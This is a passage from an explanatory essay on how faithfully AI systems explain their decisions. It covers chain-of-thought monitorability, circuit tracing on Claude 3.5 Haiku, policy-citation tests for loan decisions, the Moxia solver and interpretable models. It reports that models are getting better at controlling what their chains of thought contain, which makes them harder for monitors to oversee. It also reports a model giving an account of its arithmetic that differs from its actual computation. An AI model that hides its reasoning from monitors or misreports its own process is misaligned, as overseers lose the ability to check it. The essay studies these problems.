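A chain of thought can explain a decision only if the model does the relevant reasoning in it. It was reasonable to assume that models did so when they could not solve hard problems any other way, but this assumption is becoming less safe. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that models reason better without a chain of thought as their perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so developers try hard to reduce it. Some design changes also improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

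draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have also seen a decline. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

Developers may be able to reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards a model for chains of thought that carry information about its output. It improved monitoring in all three models tested, whose chains had become less informative, for example because training had compressed them. But a chain can be informative about an output without containing its cause. For example, the sentence "I will refuse this loan" predicts the refusal without showing what caused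 it.

### Looking inside the network

Circuit tracing avoids relying on what a model writes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The method has five steps:

1. Train a replacement for part of the network. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the replacement uses 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas.
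2. Run a prompt through the replacement. Keep the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, and add "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
3. Draw a graph of which features raise or lower which others, and remove the parts that contribute little.
4. Group related features by hand and name the groups.
5. Change some of these features in the original model, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

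Their introductory example is a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step affects the answer. The same kind of test shows that a flagpole explains its shadow. The graph also contains a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step account is incomplete.

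The addition example compares the model's computation with the model's description of it. For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. If the first path puts the sum between 88 and 97, the only candidate ending in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. That method is valid, but it does not appear in the graph. A symbolic program that reconstructed its trace afterwards could also give a valid derivation that it had not used.

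Other researchers have found similar arithmetic in other models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) finds these features in ordinary neurons of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, including one that tracks the last digit of a sum. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes addition in terms of angles. On a dial marked 0 to 9, moving 6 marks from 0 and then 9 more ends at 5, the last digit of 15. The angle and last-digit accounts may both be right, at different levels of detail.

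Lindsey and colleagues say that circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes cover a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original model until someone tests it. Its error nodes do show where the explanation is incomplete, which a symbolic trace usually doesn't do.

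Later work has made the method faster, but the gaps remain. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model do the grouping and naming, and it recovered the intermediate step for 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one. The method already worked on this kind of question, so the result does not replace the figure of a quarter. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still says that circuit tracing works for only some types of prompt, because people can't interpret all the features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a traced circuit may cover only part of the mechanism.

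Researchers are also adapting ideas first used for symbolic systems. *WASD* (2026) searches for neurons whose activity is sufficient for a given output, much as a sufficient reason is a set of facts that guarantees a decision. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) compares the steps of a written chain of thought with traced circuits.

### When a model cites a policy

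Suppose a language model refuses the loan and writes, "Section 3 of the policy requires 12 months of employment." The quotation may be accurate and the decision may comply with it, even if the policy did not influence the decision. Wang, discussing models that explain human decisions, lists several weaker systems that could produce equally good reasons. One predicts the decision and then narrates it, another writes its reasons after being given the outcome, and a third repeats familiar textbook explanations.

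To rule these out, the lender has to change the policy as well as the applicant's file:

- Change "12 months" to "6 months". The applicant with 9 months should now get the loan, and the reasons should cite the new figure.
- Remove section 3. If the model still refuses and still cites short employment, the refusal did not need the policy.
- Add an odd requirement, such as refusing anyone with more than 20 years in the same job. A model that relies on general ideas about credit would approve such people.
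- Give a second model only the file and the decision, and have it write reasons. If readers find these just as convincing, the first model's convincing reasons are not evidence that the policy mattered.

Passing these tests would be good evidence that the policy's text affects this model's decisions on applications like these. Wang would limit the claim to what the tests covered. The lender's symbolic system needs much less testing on this point because its engine can approve a loan only through rule 3, though it is still worth checking for bugs.

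Principles that a developer has trained into a model, such as honesty, are harder to test because there is no text to edit. A model that can recite a principle has learned the words but may not act on it. To test whether it does, the developer could train two versions of the model, one with the principle and one without, and compare their behaviour. Researchers could also find internal features related to the principle and alter them, as in the Texas experiment.

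### Rules extracted from a network

An apparent compromise is to keep the network and extract rules from it. For a small network this can be exact. Each of the four middle units in the loan network outputs zero on one side of a boundary and a weighted sum on the other. With three inputs, each boundary is a plane, and four planes divide space into at most 15 regions. Within a region, the whole network is a single weighted sum. It can therefore be rewritten as up to 15 rules of this form:

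$$\text{in region } k:\quad \text{approve if}\;\; 0.3 \times \text{months} + 1.1 \times \text{pension} - 9 \times \text{debt ratio} > 0.4$$

These rules would be faithful to the network, but nothing in them corresponds to "stable income", and nobody chose the number 1.1 for a reason. The list of rules also grows quickly. A network with a thousand middle units and the same three inputs can have about 167 million regions.

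The usual alternative is to train a short decision tree to imitate the network. Researchers measure the tree's fidelity, or how often the two agree. If the tree and the network agree on 95% of 10,000 applications, 500 applicants would get an explanation of a decision the network did not make. The explanation can also be wrong when the two agree. If applicants in certain districts tend to have new jobs, the tree may use length of employment to reproduce decisions the network based on postcodes. An auditor would have to change the postcode and run the network itself to discover this.

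### A solver that prints its own derivation

Another option is to limit the network to reading the input. *Moxia* (Bruno, 2026) describes a mathematics solver built this way, with 5,741 routes, each for one form of problem. On some routes a language model transcribes the problem into a fixed format, and on the others ordinary code reads it. A program called a handler then solves the problem with computer algebra.

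One example asks for the number of ways to seat 7 people at a round table so that no two of Pierre, Rosa and Thomas are neighbours. The language model writes only that there are 7 people and that 3 of them must stay apart. The handler first seats the other four, in $3! = 6$ ways. This leaves four gaps, and the three people can take different gaps in $4 \times 3 \times 2 = 24$ ways, so the answer is $6 \times 24 = 144$. The handler records each step as it works, and a separate routine turns the record into prose. That routine has no access to the problem and can't add a step. The explanation therefore reports the steps that produced the answer, which is what advocates of symbolic AI want a trace to do.

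Bruno also compared Moxia with the same language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, working alone with a chain of thought. The table shows the share of correct answers on four categories of MATH, a standard set of competition problems.

| Category | Qwen alone | Moxia |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 86.6% | 94.9% |
| Number theory | 73.3% | 94.6% |
| Counting and probability | 66.7% | 96.2% |
| Precalculus | 49.5% | 94.9% |

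Moxia solved 4,780 of 5,000 problems across all seven categories, declined to answer the other 220, and gave no wrong answers. The comparison is fair in that both sides use the same model and problems. But Bruno built the routes partly from these problems, so the results mostly measure how many forms of problem Moxia covers. Thirteen general-purpose formats produced only 14.5% of the correct answers, and 5% at the hardest level.

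Moxia did worse on problems it was not designed for. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it answered 1,100 of 1,319 and got 929 of those right (84.5%). Bruno explains that when the model turns a problem into plausible but wrong equations, the handler solves it "faithfully and wrongly". The printed derivation would then accurately record the solution to a different problem.

The handlers can be wrong as well. A user asked for the chance of rolling more than 4 on a die, and the language model transcribed the question correctly. The handler did not recognise "greater than 4", counted no matching outcomes and answered 0 instead of 1/3. Bruno changed the handler so that it declines any condition it does not recognise. For 3,142 of the correct MATH answers, Moxia also provides a theorem that the proof checker Lean has accepted. The first attempt to check these theorems found two that were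 false, although the corresponding answers were right. Bruno repaired both, but a true theorem does not prove that Moxia read the problem correctly.

DeepSeek-R1, a stronger language model, solved about 97% of a 500-problem subset of MATH in early 2025 without a symbolic solver, while Moxia solves 95.2% of the same subset. Moxia's advantages over such a model are that its derivations are faithful and that it can decline to answer. On this kind of problem, then, a person can get a faithful derivation with little or no loss of accuracy, provided that someone has already written the route.

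### Programs that language models write

Language models can also write the symbolic part. In a method called Faithful CoT, which Young describes, the model translates a question into a program in a language such as Python or Datalog, and an interpreter runs the program to get the answer. The program is therefore a faithful account of how the system got the answer, though not of why the model wrote that program. The method works only for questions that a program can express. It would suit "does this applicant meet the policy?" better than "is this applicant's explanation for a missed payment believable?"

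If the model writes a new program for every question, the lender has no program to check in advance. It would be safer for the lender to have the model write one rule base, test it, and then apply it to every applicant without the model. Bias or confusion in the model could still affect the rules, but they would be the same for every applicant, and an auditor could look for these problems before the lender refused anyone.

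This could remove one of the main obstacles to symbolic AI. Rule bases have always been slow and expensive to write, and XCON, the computer-configuration program, needed constant maintenance. If language models can do this work, a lender could have many more rules, perhaps with a written source for each. But a model can write far more rules than anyone will read, and if it chose the 12-month threshold itself, the comment beside it may be a rationalisation.

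Some tasks may not suit rules, whoever writes them. A system that decides whether a customer's message is a complaint has to handle sarcasm, spelling mistakes and many turns of phrase. A rule base for this would need exceptions to its exceptions and would probably fail on messages that a trained network handles easily.

### Interpretable models and the performance question

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black boxes and use models that are interpretable from the start. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

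She also disputed the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A learned list of three rules is about as accurate. It predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list is short enough that a defendant could object to the use of age or sex, which would be much harder with COMPAS because the company keeps its formula secret. Another example is a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, in which entrants were supposed to build a black box and explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead and reported that it was about as accurate as the black boxes they had tried.

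This strongly supports using readable models in cases like the loan example. Neither of Rudin's models had to chain rules together, as a fully symbolic system would, and an algorithm learned both from data. They were readable because they were small and used facts with familiar meanings.

Rudin limited her claim about accuracy to data of that kind, organised in tables with meaningful columns. The usual reply is that for many other important tasks there is nothing to compare, because no symbolic system can hold a conversation, translate a novel or describe a photograph nearly as well as a neural network can. Chess programmers could choose between the two approaches for longer. Hand-written scoring formulas like Deep Blue's were good enough to beat any human, but the strongest programs now score positions with neural networks.

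Some people argue that language models are hard to understand because of their subject matter, rather than because they are networks. Any program that predicted text on every topic as well as a language model does, they say, would have to contain an enormous amount of information about the world. This is plausible, but how the program organises that information could still matter. In a well-organised program, someone could find the entry for where penguins live, change it, and know what else would change. Nobody has built such a program that performs as well as a language model, so neither side can point to an example.

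### Where direct comparisons exist

The best evidence from direct comparisons concerns accuracy. Rudin's examples compare readable models with black boxes on the same data, and Bruno compares a symbolic solver with a language model on the same problems. These results show that on some tasks people can use a readable system without losing accuracy.

There is much less evidence on the explanations themselves. Chen and colleagues tested chains of thought but no symbolic system, as did Young. Bruno did not test whether anyone understood Moxia's derivations better than Qwen's. Muggleton and colleagues compared learned rules with examples alone. In the experiment with wines and mushrooms, the decision tree and the weights both explained the same network. The missing experiment would give people either a symbolic trace or an explanation of an equally accurate network, then ask them to predict decisions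 and catch mistakes.

The lender could easily run such a comparison by training a network until it agrees with the four rules on all eight kinds of applicant, so that the two systems perform equally well. Its staff would then predict decisions from traces of the rules, importance scores or a language model's written reasons. But a policy that fits into four rules is a very easy case for a symbolic trace. Explanations matter more on harder tasks, but it is also harder there to find two systems that perform equally well.

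| Check | Symbolic system | Neurosymbolic system | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the account faithful and complete? | It can be, if the engine logs every rule it tries and the decision happens inside the rules | For the symbolic part. In Moxia, the trace begins after the problem has been read | A log of the arithmetic is complete but has no stated meaning. Chains of thought often omit influences, and circuit tracing covers part of the computation |
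| Does it identify the facts that mattered? | A solver can often find them exactly, even with thousands of rules | Exactly, if the symbols are right | Single what-if questions are easy. Importance scores are approximate |
| Does it justify the rules? | Only if someone recorded the reasons | Only for the written rules | A language model can write a justification, but tests have to show that it affected the decision |
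| Do the symbols mean what they say? | An auditor can test the procedure that sets each one | Right answers are not enough, because of reasoning shortcuts | People name the features afterwards and test them by changing them |
| Can anyone understand the whole? | Yes for a few rules, and rarely for thousands | The rules may be readable, but the network that reads the input is not | Not for large networks. People can study simplified graphs of single prompts |
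| Does it help people? | Sometimes. Short rules have helped, and a long one did harm | Grouped traces have helped in a small study of symbolic explanations, but the reading step needs its own test | Chains of thought help monitors catch misbehaviour. A matched comparison with symbolic traces is missing |
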